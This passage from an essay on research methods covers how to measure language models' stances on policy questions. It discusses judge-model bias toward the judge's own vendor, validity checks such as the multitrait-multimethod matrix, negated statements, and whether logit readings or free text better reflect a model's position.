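When judges score replies one at a time, the two-answer arithmetic no longer holds, because a judge can be lenient with everyone. The comparison then needs a second subtraction. If $S(j,c)$ is the average score that judge $j$ gives subject $c$, and a bar marks an average over the other families, the lift is

$$\text{lift}_f = \big[S(f,f) - \bar{S}(\text{others},f)\big] - \big[\bar{S}(f,\text{others}) - \bar{S}(\text{others},\text{others})\big]$$

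The first bracket compares judges on the family in question, and the second removes any difference in their general leniency.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, gives an example in which the judges assign a category label instead of a quality score. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judged whether an attack had compromised the agent in 2,996 runs. Compared with the average of the other two judges, GPT-4o-mini reported a compromise 1.0 percentage point less often on runs by GPT agents and 1.5 points more often on runs by other agents. The difference, 2.4 points when calculated from unrounded figures, favours its own family. It is small, but comparing the judges only on GPT agents would have shown less than half of it.

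Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, had two of the newest judges, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, rate 400 answers by five models on a scale from 1 to 5. They then subtracted the Claude judge's score from the GPT judge's score for each answer. This difference was 0.27 points higher on GPT answers than on the rest, and 0.18 points lower on Claude answers than on the rest. Relative to the other judge, each judge therefore favored its own vendor's answers. The analysis was exploratory, and two judges are not enough to tell whether the GPT judge scores GPT answers too high or the Claude judge scores them too low.

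The judges also compared pairs of answers that the same model wrote under different instructions. Among pairs on which both judges took a side, they picked opposite winners in 51% of the pairs from GPT and 28% of the pairs from other models. A general preference for GPT text can't explain which answer a judge picked in the GPT pairs, because GPT wrote both. The judges may apply different standards to some feature of GPT's answers.

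*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) concludes that its two judges had no consistent preference for their own families, but on its accuracy measure each judge scored its own family higher than the other judge did. GPT's explanations got 0.73 from the GPT judge and 0.67 from the Gemini judge, while Gemini's got 0.90 from the Gemini judge and 0.85 from the GPT judge. Both judges gave Claude's explanations 0.77, so neither was more lenient with that outside family. On the second measure, description quality, the GPT judge scored all three families lower than the Gemini judge did. "No consistent preference" is a fair summary of both measures together, but it shouldn't reassure someone who plans to use only the accuracy measure.

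Other checks found no sign of judges favoring models from their own vendor. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), a DeepSeek judge gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 lower than a Gemini judge did, whether or not a DeepSeek model had written the text. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), the GPT judge scored Claude's answers 18.2 points higher than a GPT system's on one type of question, a larger lead than the Claude judge gave them.

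That last study and *User as Code* (2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 repeated a Gemini judge's work, also report that both judges ranked the systems in the same order. This agreement is limited evidence against a lift, because a lift changes the ranking only when it exceeds the gap between two systems. A lift of 7 points, for example, would not reverse a lead of 18. Researchers who want to know whether a lift exists need each judge's scores for each subject.

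The tasks may explain part of the difference between these results. On one type of question in *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows*, the judge only has to decide whether a predicted change to a document matches the correct one, which takes much less judgment than rating how well a companion responds to a user. Chae and colleagues cite Roytburg and others, who attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing the answers. Hedged stance replies are also hard to assess, which is a reason for caution despite the reassuring checks.

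### From quality verdicts to stance labels

Most of these studies concern quality, and none of the labels described so far records whether an answer supports or opposes a contested position. A lift of 6.7 points in choosing the better answer doesn't imply a similar error in stance coding. The nearest case is *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), where judges rated how biased an answer was. GPT-5-mini tended to give slightly lower ratings than Claude Sonnet 4 to answers from both GPT-5 and Kimi K2, which suggests it wasn't especially lenient toward its own family. But a judge can rate bias without deciding which side a balanced paragraph takes.

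A stance study also needs a different outcome measure. A judge that reads its own view into hedged replies will score some too far toward support and others too far toward opposition. These errors can cancel, so the average stance score may show no lift even when half the labels on hedged replies are wrong.

The share of labels that match the subject's logit reading doesn't have this problem. In the invented example, the match rate is 78% with a same-vendor judge and 68% with an outside judge. If both judges have a match rate of 68% on subjects from third vendors, the lift is (78 − 68) − (68 − 68), or 10 points. This correctly measures what the shared vendor adds, but it misses the other 20 points of false agreement because both judges produce them.

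### Checks for a stance study

Judges from at least three vendors should label every subject's replies. Some subjects should come from vendors that supply no judge, because their labels show how lenient each judge is in general. The researcher then computes the lift in match rate for each family and bootstraps over items, as before.

One hundred items are barely enough to detect the difference between the two judges in the example. If their judgments are unrelated, 15 replies match the logit reading only according to the same-vendor judge, and 5 only according to the outside judge. The 10-point difference then has a standard error of about 4.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from 1 to 19. With 400 items, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

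The next step is to collect blind human labels, since the lift can't show errors that all the judges make. People label a sample of replies without seeing the subject's name or any judge's label. The sample should include replies on which the judges agree as well as those on which they disagree, because the judges may all have moved a hedged reply to the same side. In the example, human coders who follow the rubric would label the 40 hedged replies neutral and bring the agreement back to 48%.

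To see which kinds of reply cause errors, the researcher can add replies written to take a known stance. Each item needs at least three, one giving conditional support, one balanced and one giving conditional opposition. The researcher mixes these with the real replies and compares the judge's labels with the intended stances. Replies written by people lack the subject model's style, so they can't show whether familiarity with that style affects the judge. The subject model can write the replies instead, but then people have to check that each one takes the intended stance. Replies written to order may also be clearer than natural ones, so the judge's error rate on them is probably a lower bound on its error rate for natural replies.

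The last check uses the judge's own answers to the items. The researcher puts the same questions to the judge, by a logit reading or by sampled short answers, and adds the results to a regression on the judge's labels:

$$\text{label}_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta \times \text{human label}_i + \theta \times \text{judge's own answer}_{ij} + \text{error}$$

If the judge reads only the text, $\theta$ should be near zero. Suppose people label 40 replies neutral, and the judge itself supports the items behind 24 of them and opposes the items behind the other 16. If its labels average 3.4 on the first group and 2.8 on the second, they differ by 0.6 points in the direction of its own views.

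Part of the 0.6 could still be real. A balanced reply may lean slightly in a direction that the human scale is too coarse to record, and a subject from the judge's vendor probably leans the same way as the judge. To separate the two explanations, the researcher rewrites each reply so that every argument for the charge becomes an equally strong argument against it, and vice versa. If the judge was responding to the text, its label should move to the other side of neutral. If the label doesn't move, the judge's own lean is the more likely cause.

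### What models from different vendors still share

Vendors train their models on much of the same public text. Some also train on the output of another company's model, which is called *distillation* when the aim is to reproduce that model's behaviour. A judge from another vendor may therefore be less independent than it seems, and outsiders usually can't find out how much two models have in common. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Goel and others that judges favour models that behave like them, and models from different vendors can behave alike.

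This can make a small lift misleading. If the outside judge's views match the subject's logit reading on 70% of items instead of 50%, agreement is 76% under the outside judge and 78% under the same-vendor judge. The lift shrinks from 10 points to 2, but false agreement under the outside judge rises from 20 points to 28. A crossed panel therefore detects less when the vendors' models are more alike.

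Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. If each of three judges mislabels 30% of hedged replies independently, their majority is wrong on about 22% of them, but if they all mislabel the same replies, the majority is wrong on 30%. The earlier formula for the effective number of paraphrased items also applies to judges: $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to about $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones.

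Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges. Awuni and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Kohli, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By this formula, a correlation of only 0.44 is enough to reduce nine judges to two effective votes.

On some contested items, every available model takes the same side. If they all support a congestion charge, a panel of models has no judge that opposes it, and a unanimous label of "support" could reflect either the reply's text or the models' shared view. Swapping the sides of the arguments can expose that view, provided the judges recognise the reversed arguments as equally strong. Otherwise the researcher needs people to read the replies, including people who oppose the charge.

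## What agreement and disagreement can show

Suppose a model's two readings match on most items, and the researcher has ruled out judge-made agreement and allowed for noise. She could then make any of four claims about the model, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | What it needs beyond agreement between the formats |
|---|---|
| The result is not an artefact of one format | Evidence that the two readings don't share a source of error |
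| The model has a stable disposition on the item | The same stance across new samples, paraphrases, negated statements, languages and system prompts |
| The disposition predicts conduct in other tasks | Separate measurements of what the model does |
| The model believes what it states | A theory of what belief would be in a language model, and evidence that bears on it |

A *disposition* here is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whatever produces it.

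Agreement between logits and free text best supports the weakest claim, that the measured position isn't only an effect of the answer format. If a model's support for a congestion charge came only from a preference for the letter "A", its prose wouldn't show the same support. But both measurements usually use the same statement in the same language, so a loaded term can still shift both in the same direction. Researchers can test for this by changing the wording in both formats at once.

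To show that a model has a stable disposition, a researcher has to vary more than the wording of the question. A model that agrees with a statement under twenty English wordings may still disagree with it in Polish. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a proposal for evaluating language models, suggests asking about the same thing directly, in paraphrase and in another language. The researcher's claim then covers the range of prompts she tried.

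### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a standard way for psychologists to examine agreement between methods. It requires convergent validity, which means that different methods of measuring the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, which means that a measure doesn't correlate too highly with measures of other things. Testing for both takes at least two traits and two methods.

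In an invented example, a researcher tests 40 models on road charges and rent control, using only statements in favour of each policy. She calculates each model's average agreement score per topic from each reading, then correlates these scores across the models. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Road charges, logit | Rent control, logit | Road charges, free text | Rent control, free text |
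|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road charges, logit | (0.85) | | | |
| Rent control, logit | 0.64 | (0.83) | | |
| Road charges, free text | 0.58 | 0.50 | (0.80) | |
| Rent control, free text | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 | (0.82) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. The same topic measured by different methods should correlate well above zero. These correlations are 0.58 and 0.56.
2. They should exceed the correlations between different topics measured by different methods. Those are 0.50 and 0.48, so the margin is small, and with 40 models it could easily be chance.
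3. They should also exceed the correlations between different topics measured by the same method. Those are 0.64 and 0.61, so the data fail.
4. The topics should relate to one another in the same pattern under every method. Checking this takes at least three topics.

A model's logit score on road charges predicts its free-text score on rent control almost as well as it predicts its free-text score on road charges (0.58). Most of the agreement between the readings therefore comes from something the two topics have in common. A researcher who had tested only road charges would have missed this and reported that the readings agree. The common factor could be a political leaning, since models that favour one policy may favour the other, or a habit of agreeing with statements. Reversing half the statements would distinguish these explanations.

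A study of a single model can compute the correlations across items instead of across models. The second trait must then be something else the model can report about each item, such as its estimate of how many people support the policy. If the model's free-text stance correlates as highly with that estimate as with its logit stance, the readings may be measuring the model's estimate of the policy's popularity.

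Agreement without discriminant validity is common in real data. Campbell and Fiske reanalyse a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74 when classmates rated both, but classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the first three requirements to language models that play users with assigned personalities. In its main dataset, 99% of 360 tests met the requirement of a correlation above zero, with an average correlation of 0.73, but only 68% met all three requirements.

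Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on one scale. Agreement is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar and of validity when they are very different. Comparing answers across two option orders is close to the reliability end, as is comparing a logit reading with a forced choice from the same prompt. Free prose differs more from a logit reading, so agreement between those two is stronger evidence of validity.

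In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and tested for convergent and discriminant validity. They took the answers to both questionnaires from the log probabilities of the rating options, so agreement between the two shows little about what the models would write. They also calculated the correlations across simulated respondents, which they created by adding short biographies to the prompt. A high correlation therefore shows that a model plays these people consistently, but not how it answers without a biography.

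In social science, most checks on language models cover only convergence. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading journals. Researchers checked convergent validity in 38 of the tasks according to the review's chart, or 39 according to its text. They reported no validation for 8 tasks, and checked only one aspect of validity for 28 of the other 42. In nearly all these tasks the model labels text, as a judge does, and the review mostly leaves out studies of models' own behaviour. Its figures therefore describe checks on judges rather than on stance readings.

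Some of these convergence checks were also weak. In 16 tasks, the researchers compared the model's labels with those of another computational method. Desai and colleagues note that such agreement means little unless someone has validated the other method too. Agreement between a judge and a logit reading likewise means little if neither has been validated.

### A model that agrees with a statement and its negation

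Suppose a model's logits put nearly all the probability on "agree" both for the statement that the city should charge drivers and for the statement that it should not. When a user asks in free text what the model thinks, it writes a paragraph supporting the charge if the user favours it and a paragraph opposing the charge if the user opposes it.

Suppose a model agrees with both a statement supporting a policy and its negation, whether its answers are read from logits or from free text. If it does this for 50 policies, a researcher who codes each answer by the side of the policy it takes will find support on 50 statements and opposition on the other 50. Both readings give the same result for every statement, so the match rate is 100%, kappa is 1 and the mean shift is zero, but the model has no position on any of the policies.

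The failure shows up only when she compares each statement with its negation, as in the earlier check for a preference for "yes". If $a(S)$ is the model's agreement with a statement, from −1 to 1, and $a(\neg S)$ its agreement with the negation, then

$$\text{position} = \frac{a(S) - a(\neg S)}{2}, \qquad \text{habit of agreeing} = \frac{a(S) + a(\neg S)}{2}$$

A firm supporter of the charge scores 1 and −1 on the two statements, which gives a position of 1 and a habit of 0. The model that agrees with everything has a position of 0 and a habit of 1. A neutral model has 0 for both, so the habit score distinguishes it from the model that agrees with everything. Researchers should compute both numbers for each reading before comparing the readings.

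Real models show milder versions of this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites a study by Dorner and others in which three models tended to agree both with personality statements and with statements scored in the opposite direction. The bias reached 1.5 points on the answer scale.

Whether such a habit is an error depends on the research question. Campbell and Fiske point out that one tester's unwanted response habit can be the trait another tester wants to measure. For someone studying flattery, the agreement between formats in the example is good evidence that the model flatters users in both.

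### Models that all answer alike

The two readings can also agree on most items without giving any information about how models differ. In another invented example, ten models answer 100 items. On 90 items, all the models take the same side in both formats. On the other 10, each model's two readings are random and independent, with support and opposition equally likely. Each model's readings then match on about 95 items. But the models differ only on the 10 random items, so their ranking by logit reading is unrelated to their ranking by free text.

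To check for this, the researcher can compare each model's logit reading with a different model's free text. In the example, the match rate is still about 95%. She can therefore say which of those 90 policies all ten models support and which they oppose, but not that the readings measure anything specific to one model.

The reliability ceiling applies to differences between models as well. If the models' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 points and each measured average has a standard error of 0.10, the reliability of the differences is

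$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.20$$

Across these models, the expected correlation between even two measurements of the same thing is only 0.20. A low correlation between two leaderboards can therefore mean that the models hardly differ. More items, or items on which the models disagree, would make the comparison informative.

### From stated positions to conduct

Contreras tested whether models' descriptions of themselves predict what they do. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as giving more background than the user asked for, and had 25 models answer each one 30 times. The answers to 100 of the items formed five scales, all with an internal reliability of at least 0.93. Each model then replied five times to 20 ordinary user requests. Three judge models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. No judge rated a model from its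 own vendor.

The table shows the correlations across the 25 models:

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge ratings | Human and judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

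People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports hardly predicted that behavior. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the gap, since it would have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The gap is clearest for guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse, where human ratings were most reliable but did not correlate positively with the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports placed it slightly below average in guardedness, but people rated it as much more guarded.

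Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

For the seven models with log probabilities, scores computed from the token probabilities correlated at 0.999 with averages of the sampled answers. This match is expected and is not evidence that the answers predict behaviour. When Contreras replaced the agreement statements with short scenarios on the same themes, the new ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the old one (average correlation −0.07). Both versions were multiple choice, so changing the kind of question was enough to change the ranking.

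The judges' ratings of responsiveness followed the models' self-descriptions much more closely than the human ratings did. A researcher using only judges would have concluded that self-report works on this scale. The evidence for this difference is a single uncorrected test (p = 0.04), and Contreras calls it suggestive. The difference fits the earlier point that outside judges can also create false agreement.

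The questionnaire concerns style and caution, so its failure doesn't show that stated positions on policy fail too. For values, the nearest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who found a mostly weak link between stated values and ratings of fictional actions. To show that a model's stated support for a congestion charge affects its conduct, a researcher has to measure that conduct. She could ask the model to draft one petition for the charge and one against it, then have people rate how persuasive each is without knowing the model's stated position. She would need many policies and several tasks, and should choose them before looking at the model's stances.

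If the model writes equally good petitions for both sides, its stated position doesn't predict this kind of help. The stance readings may still be correct. A developer may well want a model that gives an opinion when asked and helps both sides equally.

### Belief

A press officer can give an employer's position in interviews, questionnaires and written statements, and work hard to advance it, without believing it. Similarly, post-training could lead a model to state a position consistently across formats and act on it, but this would not be enough to show that the model believes it.

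How much more evidence it would take to show that a model believes its stated position depends on what belief is. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to speak, reason and act as if it were true. On that view, consistent conduct across many tasks would provide most of the evidence needed. Others hold that belief also requires an internal state that represents what is believed and plays the right part in reasoning. Testing for such a state would mean examining the network's internal workings.

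Logits don't directly show what a model believes, even though the network computes them internally. A 70% probability on "agree" is the chance that the model will give that answer to that prompt, not its confidence that the statement is true. Contreras likewise warns against treating self-report scores as evidence of inner states. A researcher can describe what a model states, and how consistently, without deciding whether the model believes it.

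### Which reading has the better claim

When the readings disagree, some researchers would trust the probabilities. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) provides the strongest support for this. It compares two ways of testing a model on English. One is to check directly whether "are" is more probable than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The other is to quote those words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second method tests more than grammar, because the model also has to report what it would predict.

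Hu and Levy tested six models on four tasks, such as predicting a word or picking the grammatical sentence. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as asking them questions, or better. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. A wrong answer to a question therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Hu and Levy compare this to the linguist's distinction between *competence*, what a speaker knows, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion.

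The argument for measuring stances from logits is that every reply is a sample from the model's probabilities, and a hedged paragraph may reflect training in how to talk about politics more than the model's underlying lean. The probabilities can show that lean, and reading them doesn't require a judge.

Hu and Levy compared asking a model a question with not asking one, and they measured token probabilities in both cases. Their comparison doesn't separate logit readings of a survey question from free-text readings, because both involve asking a question. Applying their direct method to a stance would mean comparing the probabilities of the sentences "The city should charge drivers" and "The city should not charge drivers" with no question at all, which would mostly measure which sentence is more likely to appear in text. Hu and Levy could show that the direct method did better because grammar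 has correct answers, whereas a contested policy has none. They tested older models, none of them a chat model, and they don't reject prompting in general.

Other researchers would trust the text because it is what users read. The strongest version of their argument is that a study of what a chatbot tells people about a congestion charge is trying to explain the chatbot's replies, so a logit reading that differs from those replies is a wrong prediction.

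The researcher's open prompt is also only one format. Users ask leading questions, request speeches and push back, so a free-text reading represents what they see only if the researcher's prompts resemble theirs. Some software uses models to make choices rather than write prose, such as labeling a post "allow" or "remove". A forced-choice or logit reading is closer to that behavior than an essay on free speech is.

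Each side therefore has a good argument for a different purpose. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, reach a similar conclusion about people and organisations. They compared the texts of 348 participants in a European Union consultation on AI with the same participants' survey answers. A language model scored each text for concern about safety. Its scores were almost identical in five runs but correlated at only 0.03 with the survey answers. The scores measured how prominently a text raised the concern, while the survey measured how strong the concern was. Business associations expressed more concern in their public texts than in the survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina argue that the texts are a poor measure of survey attitudes but can still be a good measure of public communication.

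When the dispute is about more than purpose, a third set of tasks can help settle it. The researcher collects the model's replies to realistic user requests and its choices from lists, then checks whether the logit reading or the free text predicts them better. Items where the free text is neutral but the logit reading leans to one side are especially useful. If the lean predicts which side the model takes when a user later insists, the probabilities contain information that the free text left out. If it doesn't, the lean may just be a preference for a label. The free text is the better measure if its stance predicts the replies to realistic requests and adding the logit reading doesn't improve the prediction.

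### Whether there is a position to find

A more radical view, which disagrees with both sides, is that a language model has one tendency for each kind of prompt and no position behind them that a better method could uncover. Training rewards likely or well-rated text in each context, and doesn't directly require the letter a model gives for a survey question to express the same stance as the paragraph it writes for an open one.

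The view can be put in a form that data could support or refute. Let $x_{if}$ be the score on item $i$ in format $f$:

$$x_{if} = m_f + s_i + d_{if} + e_{if}$$

Here $m_f$ is the format's average score, $s_i$ is the part of the stance that carries over from one format to another, $d_{if}$ is the part that appears only in that format, and $e_{if}$ is noise. If the format-specific parts are unrelated and equally large in two formats, the correlation between the formats after correction for noise is

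$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(d)}$$

A corrected correlation of 0.75 would mean that three quarters of the reliable variation between items carries over from one format to another. The radical view predicts a value that stays near zero as researchers add formats, with an interval narrow enough to exclude moderate values. It also implies that no reading predicts behavior outside its own format. A clearly positive value across many formats would count against this view, provided that negated statements rule out a habit of agreeing with any statement.

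Disagreement between two readings isn't enough to establish the radical view that the model has no position. The causes described earlier, such as noise, judge errors and a missing neutral option, can all produce disagreement even if the model has a position. Likewise, the gap between the consultation texts and the survey isn't evidence that business associations have no views on AI.

A reliable difference between formats can also be a finding. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, argue that what researchers label "method" in Campbell and Fiske's matrix often has its own meaning, and that researchers shouldn't automatically treat it as error. Suppose a model supports a congestion charge in nearly every multiple-choice run and opposes it in nearly every essay, when both formats offer the same options. Its behaviour is stable and predictable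 within each format, but it has no single stance on that item, and a report should give both stances and the conditions that produce them. The same model may still have a position on abortion that holds in every format.
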